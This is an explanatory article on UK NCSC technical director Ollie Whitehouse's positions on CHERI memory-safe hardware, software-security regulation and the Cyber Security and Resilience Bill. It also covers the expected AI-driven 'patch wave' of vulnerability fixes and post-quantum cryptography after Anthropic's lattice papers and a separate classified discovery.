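Whitehouse's favoured technical example is CHERI. Programs find their data through pointers, which on an ordinary processor are just numbers for locations in memory. CHERI replaces them with *capabilities*, each of which contains the address, the limits of the memory the program may reach from it, and what the program may do there. The processor checks these limits and permissions every time the program uses a capability, and a hidden tag prevents the program from forging one by writing the right numbers into memory. If a program has a capability for a 64-byte space and tries to write a 65th byte, the processor stops it before it overwrites anything.

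An attack that would have taken over the program then usually just crashes it. That is a large improvement, though a crash still matters if the program controls a water pump. CHERI can also divide a program into compartments, so that an attacker who takes over the part that displays images cannot read passwords held in another part. It does not prevent ordinary mistakes in logic, such as a missing password check.

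In *CHERI* (2026), the slides for his March keynote in Cambridge, Whitehouse tried to turn this into a business case. The slides link to reports of flaws in network products from Citrix, Ivanti and WatchGuard, and of a 32-year-old bug in a remote-access program. The benefits he listed for makers included faster development, lower staff costs and "the patches that never were". Customers could use products for longer, and both sides might spend less on compliance and liability. He also listed avoided breaches, giving the example of xz, a widely used compression tool in which someone planted a backdoor. Because the backdoor was deliberate code and not an overflow, memory limits alone would not have stopped it, and the protection would have to come from compartments.

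The slides name these benefits but don't quantify them, so the keynote was more a plan for calculating CHERI's value than a calculation. One of the most important comparisons is with rewriting old programs in a memory-safe language, which Whitehouse expected to cost more than adapting them for CHERI. The difference depends on how much the code has to change for CHERI. According to the government's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research*, developers need to rewrite code to get the full benefit.

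Whitehouse's list of barriers included the cost of parts, the quality of programming tools, availability and incentives. CHERI has the same problem as other security features, in that a customer cannot see it. A planned ETSI standard could help by defining levels of memory safety that buyers could specify in a contract, according to the University of Cambridge, where much of the research takes place. He hoped that developers would come to use CHERI processors for prototypes as a matter of course, and that moving old code to them would become easy. (His third goal reads "To not use CHERI is unavoidable", presumably the reverse of what he meant.)

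The government broadly agrees with him. At the same conference, Finn (2026), in *DSIT at CHERI Blossoms 2026*, committed the department to supporting the next phase of adoption and asked the industry for "evidence-based adoption stories". A few such stories now exist. Microsoft described its own use of CHERI in May 2026, and the next version of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, will support it, according to the CHERI Alliance's *AI Doesn't Need a Kill Switch. It Needs Boundaries*. These are small, specialised chips. The main processors in phones and servers run far more old software, so adopting CHERI there will be harder.

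### From guidance to law

In 2023 Whitehouse said that the NCSC would start with guidance, the government would then issue codes of practice, and legislation would follow only if shortcomings remained. He worried that regulation could not adapt as technology changed, and that companies already faced conflicting rules in different countries. He thought voluntary principles could work, though he conceded that some vendors would follow them only if customers pushed. That view is hard to reconcile with his argument about the market, because few customers will push if most of them choose on price and cannot see security.

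In his 2024 speech, Whitehouse said that regulation was not keeping pace with technology and probably never would, according to the NCSC's press release. Computer Weekly reported that he also wanted fines for negligence when companies sold insecure software. These positions can be compatible, because a law against negligence does not have to list technical measures that will soon be out of date. Computer Weekly itself predicted that Britain would probably need legislation to make suppliers liable, but that this was at least a decade away and software companies would seriously oppose it.

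The middle step came in May 2025 with the voluntary code for software vendors. By March 2026 the government was offering up to £5 million for projects to help organisations adopt it, according to the *CTO at NCSC Summary* newsletter. In his 2025 ETSI interview, Whitehouse described an "arc" that began with transparency and ended with "more regulation and legislation", which he said would be needed because the country probably could not reach its aim without them. But for now he wanted to see how much market forces would achieve with better information.

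A stronger criticism from 2025, that vendors face minimal regulatory pressure, came from Joseph Jarnecki, a research fellow at RUSI, not from Whitehouse. SC Media UK's *UK Cyber Experts Warn of Weak Market Incentives* attributed it to the NCSC, citing The Record, but in The Record's article it was Jarnecki who said Britain had imposed "a very low regulatory burden on vendors". He also described the measures in the blog post as "lots of carrots" and noted that the NCSC has little or no power to make policy.

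Whitehouse's order of action has stayed the same, with law as the last resort, but in 2023 he thought law might not be necessary, and by 2025 he expected to need it. He was already open to regulation in 2017, when he praised the Bank of England's demands on financial firms. Jarnecki's best example suggests that Whitehouse could turn to law sooner. Makers of internet-connected devices kept using easily guessed default passwords until Parliament banned them, even though the fix was simple and well known.

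### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the main cyber security law now before Parliament, does little about any of this. It updates 2018 regulations that cover essential services such as energy, health, transport and drinking water, along with some digital services. Ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025 and carried it over into a new session in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. MPs debated its remaining stages on 16 June and voted 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, as recorded in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December 2026.

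It would require organisations to report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it and to send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The NCSC would receive these reports alongside the regulators. They would cover significant breaches of a system's security even if the service kept running, which should give the agency some of the evidence that Whitehouse says is missing. Data centres and companies that provide or manage digital services would also have to tell customers who had probably been harmed.

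The government has considered going further. In August it floated a ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*). An amendment of 19 October would help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

The Bill still mostly covers organisations that run important services, not the companies that make their technology. If attackers got into an electricity company through a badly made firewall, the company would have to report it, but the Bill would not generally make the firewall's maker pay. Jarnecki told The Record in 2025 that the Bill was never meant to deal with the quality of technology products in general. According to Westminster Brief, the government defended the narrow scope of the existing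 regulations when it presented the Bill to Parliament, saying "We regulate only where we must". The NCSC called the planned Bill "a crucial step" in 2024, but added that Britain might need further legislation.

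## AI-driven vulnerability discovery and the change of encryption

Whitehouse was hopeful about AI when he started at the NCSC. In December 2023 he told Infosecurity Magazine that he was excited by a challenge from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to find and fix vulnerabilities automatically. He saw it as a way to "eradicate technical debt at pace". By May 2026 he expected AI to cause a rush of urgent updates, and in December 2026 he briefed journalists about a newly discovered threat to encryption.

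### Early hopes for automatic repair

To clear technical debt, someone has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and release it, and then every customer has to install it. Automated tools of the kind DARPA wanted can speed up the early steps, but they do little for a hospital that cannot restart its servers on a weekday. In 2023 Whitehouse talked about finding and fixing flaws, and much of his later advice concerns installing the fixes.

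He also approved of AI companies looking for weaknesses in their own products. Most had set up internal red teams, which attack their employer's systems, and had "not waited to be outed". Whitehouse thought this was a change from the old habit of securing a product only after someone had broken into it, and he partly credited voluntary initiatives such as Secure by Design. His praise was generous, since a company can have a red team and still ignore what it finds. He also praised the guidelines for secure AI development that the NCSC had launched that November, which 21 national agencies signed.

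In these remarks, Whitehouse treats AI systems as software that needs protection from attackers. He does not appear to have commented publicly on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, or on people losing control of AI.

### The patch wave

Whitehouse made his main forecast about AI on 1 May 2026, in the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. He wrote that all organisations have technical debt, whether they make technology or only use it, and that AI was proving able to exploit this debt "at scale and at pace" in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals".

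The NCSC therefore expected a "forced correction" in every type of software, including open source and services that suppliers run for their customers, according to extracts in Paganini (2026), *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Users would face a "patch wave", with many updates to install in a short time.

In finance, a correction is a fall in prices that had risen too high. The comparison works fairly well here, because makers could leave old flaws unfixed with little consequence while finding them took scarce experts many weeks. Once AI makes the flaws easy to find, makers have to pay for the repairs they put off. Whitehouse had long argued that the market gives makers too little reason to fix flaws by choice, which is presumably why he called the correction "forced".

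The wave can come even if software makers find the flaws before attackers do. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 from the public while software makers used them to repair their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Every repair means another patch, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program for clues to the flaw. A customer who delays installing the patch may then be in more danger than before it came out.

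Whitehouse limited his claim to skilled users of AI. Access to a particular model may matter less than skill. In May the hosts of the security podcast Risky Business said that two researchers, James Kettle and Niels Provos, had shown that "any model" could find unknown flaws as Mythos did (Wilson and Gray, *You can't patch the bugpocalypse*). Kettle and Provos are experts, so their results are consistent with Whitehouse's condition. The results also suggest that withholding the best models gains less time than it seems to.

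### What organisations should do

Whitehouse's first advice to security teams was to find and reduce whatever an outsider can reach from the internet. They should start at the edge of the network, with equipment such as firewalls, and work inwards through cloud services to the machines on their own premises. If they cannot update everything, they should update the exposed systems first and then the critical security systems.

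They should also let suppliers install updates automatically where possible, including on embedded devices, so that staff can deal with the systems that need manual work. The best option is "hot patching", which changes a program without interrupting the service. The NCSC wanted organisations to update by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, where a faulty update could injure someone.

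For everything else, he recommended ranking updates by risk, for example with Stakeholder Specific Vulnerability Categorisation (SSVC). In SSVC, priority depends on factors such as whether attackers are already using a flaw and how exposed the system is. If a company had a severe flaw in an internal print server that nobody was exploiting, and a less severe one in its remote-access gateway that criminals were using, SSVC would put the gateway first. The NCSC said organisations should patch immediately when attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, especially on an internet-facing system.

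Whitehouse wrote that organisations would have to replace products that no longer receive updates or "bring them back within support", especially where outsiders can reach them. This may be the most expensive part of his advice, since owners have to replace machines that still work. He also asked makers to prevent flaws through memory safety and containment, with CHERI as an example. He told larger organisations to check that their suppliers, including the open-source projects they relied on, were ready.

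Morey Haber, chief security adviser at the security vendor BeyondTrust, doubted that most companies could patch fast enough after a report that US officials might cut federal agencies' patching deadline from an average of three weeks to three days. He told Infosecurity Magazine that many organisations scan for vulnerabilities only monthly or quarterly. A company that scans monthly learns of a new flaw about two weeks late on average, so it would often miss a three-day deadline before it knew there was anything to patch. This delay is a good argument for automatic updates, which do not have to wait for a scan.

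### Why faster patching is not enough

Whitehouse discussed these limits on Risky Business on 18 May. The programme called the coming surge of flaws the "bugpocalypse" and summarised his view that "patch faster" would help organisations only up to a point. He said they would also need to expose less to the internet and make better decisions about system design, according to Wilson and Gray (2026), *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*.

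Customers cannot install a patch until the maker releases it. Suppose attackers find a flaw 30 days before the patch is released, and a company then takes 20 days to install it. The company is vulnerable for 50 days. Even if it installed the patch in three days, it would still be vulnerable for 33. If it had taken the system off the internet beforehand, outsiders could not have reached the flaw directly during that time. Better design reduces the remaining risk, for example by preventing someone who breaks into a web server from going straight on to the payroll system.

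This matters more if AI helps attackers find more of these *zero-days*, flaws that have no patch yet. Whitehouse had already prioritised exposed systems in the blog post, so in the interview he changed his emphasis more than his position.

### How well the forecast has held up

The best early evidence came from the Firefox browser. Lionel Litty, the head of security at Menlo Security, said that Mozilla, its developer, had just fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Claude Mythos, compared with 22 found by the previous version of Claude. That is about 12 times as many, in a program whose source code has been open to inspection for decades. Computer Weekly quoted Litty in *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, its report on Whitehouse's post.

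However, the 271 flaws may have created almost no extra work for users, because a browser maker can put many fixes into one release and most copies of Firefox update themselves. The total also doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. The Firefox findings support Whitehouse's claim that AI can expose old weaknesses in bulk, but Firefox is nearly the easiest case for getting fixes to users, and a discontinued firewall with the same number of flaws would be far worse.

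In the same article, Computer Weekly wrote that it remained to be seen whether Mythos would change vulnerability discovery or was "a load of hot air". By July, however, Risky Business was confident that the models' offensive abilities were real, but described the bugpocalypse as "late-running" because attackers did not yet seem able to make full use of them (Wilson (2026), *What to do 'til the bugpocalypse gets here*). The guest, Brad Arkin, complained that the industry was putting too much effort into fixing individual bugs and too little into whole classes of them. His argument is close to what Whitehouse asks of makers.

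The size of the wave is harder to establish. Carl Heaton, who runs a technology consultancy in Sheffield, wrote that his company's software had logged 94,513 newly catalogued vulnerabilities between 1 April and 14 July, or about 900 a day (Heaton (2026), *What's your answer to the patch tsunami?*). At that rate, the total for a year would be almost 330,000, about 11 times the 29,000 disclosed in 2023. An increase that large is probably due partly to how the software counts, perhaps by including duplicates or revised entries, so the figure is weak evidence for the size of the wave.

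Heaton's proportions may be more useful. Only 173 of the vulnerabilities were on the US government's list of those confirmed to have been exploited, and about 1.1% had public attack code. Even on his very high count, 1.1% is about ten new flaws a day. A security team could plausibly deal with those first, which supports Whitehouse's advice to rank by risk. The 173 is a minimum, though, because the list can't include flaws whose exploitation has gone unnoticed.

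Later reports raised doubts about the quality of the repairs. *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the company Terra Security had seen a leap in vulnerabilities in code that was supposed to be fixed. *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed* (Kobie, 2026) covered a study that warned against handing repairs to AI while staff still struggle to understand what is wrong. If these findings are typical, some systems will stay vulnerable even when their owners install every update on time. The findings also make Whitehouse's 2023 hope look optimistic, because finding flaws seems to have become easier sooner than repairing them well.

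The NCSC still expects most of the danger to come later. In November 2026 it warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed (NCSC's *Cyber chief*). The warning came from the agency, not Whitehouse, but its diagnosis is much the same as his.

### Post-quantum cryptography

At the end of November, AI's effect on encryption became the more urgent subject. Secure connections usually begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are very hard for ordinary computers, such as splitting a huge number into its two prime factors in the case of RSA. A large, reliable quantum computer could do this quickly, as cryptographers have known since the mid-1990s.

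*Post-quantum cryptography* replaces these problems with others that should be hard for quantum computers too. It runs on ordinary phones and laptops. The two main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, and both rely on problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One such problem is called learning with errors:

b = As + e (mod q)

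The table of numbers A and the result b are public, s is the secret, and e is a list of small random errors. Anyone could find s with ordinary algebra if there were no errors, but the errors build up as an attacker combines the equations, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover s in general. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a *structured* version, in which A follows a pattern. The pattern makes the keys smaller and the calculations faster, but it might also help an attacker.

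### Anthropic's attack on lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice results found by one of its AI models. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets bigger.

This is less serious for the standards than it sounds, because an attack that is faster on enormous problems can be much slower at the sizes people use. Suppose, as an illustration, that the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ n)³. When n is 4,096, the old attack needs 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one needs only 2¹⁷²⁸. But when n is 256, the old attack needs 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one needs 2⁵¹².

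Whitehouse responded on 1 December. He described the work as a theoretical advance on one of the problems behind post-quantum cryptography and concluded that it did not threaten ML-KEM or ML-DSA, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*. The NCSC said a practical attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer" (Woollacott (2026), *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Whitehouse told organisations to keep to the existing timetable and budget for changing their encryption. He added that clearly understanding their data, assets and suppliers would improve their security in other ways.

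The papers are public, so outside cryptographers can check this claim, and some already have. Anthropic shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). They found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical (CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026)). They also agreed that the transition should continue, because a quantum computer could break the older systems in use today with far fewer resources.

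The group was more cautious than Whitehouse about the future. It expected someone to improve the attack soon, and said the key question was whether improvements would make the standards easier to break. It advised organisations to use the highest security level they can, and encouraged hybrids, which combine two methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker must break both. The NCSC's statement about "any realistic future computer" is therefore best read as a judgement on the attack as published.

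### Cryptographic agility

Whitehouse also said in his statement that "cryptographic agility" should be an important part of the transition. Two days later, in the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility*, a colleague who signs as Flo D explained that an agile organisation can swap a weak algorithm for a better one while its services keep running. Organisations can have more or less of this ability.

When a browser connects to a website, it sends a list of the encryption algorithms it supports, and the server picks one that it supports too. A software update can usually add a new algorithm to both the browser and the server. But if a payment terminal has one algorithm fixed in its hardware, its owner may have to replace it. Organisations must first add the post-quantum methods and later remove the old ones. If they never remove the old ones, an attacker may be able to make a connection use a weaker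 method.

An organisation cannot do any of this until it knows where it uses encryption. On the podcast *Code and Country* in July 2025, Whitehouse had discussed the urgent need to catalogue these dependencies. His advice on the patch wave also starts with finding out what the organisation has. Anthropic's results strengthen the case for cataloguing encryption. If someone makes the attack practical, organisations that can swap algorithms will have a much easier time than those that treated ML-KEM as their final change.

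### The undisclosed discovery

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The NSA gave no details, so readers could easily assume it meant Anthropic's papers.

Whitehouse told journalists the next day that the discovery was separate from the Anthropic research. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported him as saying that it related to "other algorithms in use" and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work. He said the discovery was new and valid, and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether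 the threat involved quantum computers. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

He said there was "no immediate threat" and that people should not worry about their bank accounts. He expected the danger to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. The American agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", though the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately.

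Nobody outside the classified channels can verify these claims. Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, listed three possible explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Someone may have found a new way to attack a problem such as the one behind RSA, a more efficient quantum attack on it, or a better way to correct errors in quantum computers. He said that no public information made any of the three more or less likely, but that an efficient attack that ran on ordinary computers would be "fairly serious".

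How long Whitehouse's reassurance holds depends on which of these is true. If the attack needs a quantum computer, criminals will probably not have one for a long time. If it runs on ordinary computers but is very expensive, protection from criminals lasts only until someone makes it cheaper. If it is cheap but secret, protection lasts only until someone else, or another AI model, finds it. His confidence about criminals suggests one of the first two, but this is a guess about what he knows.

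The official advice to move to post-quantum cryptography suggests that the discovery affected the older public-key methods this cryptography replaces. Postlethwaite also inferred from the statements that the people with full information still consider the new methods robust.

### Deadlines that "aren't optional"

The discovery did not change the NCSC's timetable. The press gave the deadline for the most important systems as both the end of 2030 and 2031, but these are the same date. The NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*, from March 2025, set three phases:

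| Period | Work to complete |
|---|---|
| To 2028 | Find the encryption that needs upgrading and make a plan |
| 2028 to 2031 | Carry out the highest-priority upgrades |
| 2031 to 2035 | Move all systems, services and products |

In a statement on 2 December 2026, Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, called for urgent action but also "a measured approach". The statement gave the second deadline as 1 January 2031, according to KBY Technologies, so an organisation that reads "by 2031" as the end of that year would be a year late.

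Whitehouse was blunter at the briefing, where he said some people might see the dates as looser than the NCSC intended and added, "These aren't optional." He also rejected the excuse that powerful quantum computers "may never turn up". A good reason to move before they do is that a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. When the NCSC published the timetable, Whitehouse had said it would help keep "today's confidential information" secure in future.

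But the timetable is guidance, and the NCSC cannot fine a company for missing it. "Not optional" therefore describes what Whitehouse thinks organisations need to do more than what anyone will make them do. The agency's position is also a little awkward, because it says the new threat is real but has not brought any date forward. The agency may have allowed for such a discovery when it set the dates, or the discovery may still be a long way from practical use, but the public cannot tell which.

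Whitehouse also told Martin and other journalists that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of UK internet traffic. He did not explain how this was measured, at least in the published account. The figure is plausible if it mostly reflects browsers and large websites, where a few companies can upgrade millions of connections at once. It is a much weaker guide to how well factory control systems or ministries' private networks are protected, which may carry little traffic but need protection more. It also excludes the digital signatures that prove a website's identity, which need a separate upgrade.

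For most people, he said, reputable services and devices with automatic updates "will automatically get the uplift". The NCSC says small businesses can mostly rely on their suppliers in the same way. Large organisations with old or custom-built systems will find the change harder, and many of them will also have to deal with the patch wave on the same equipment.
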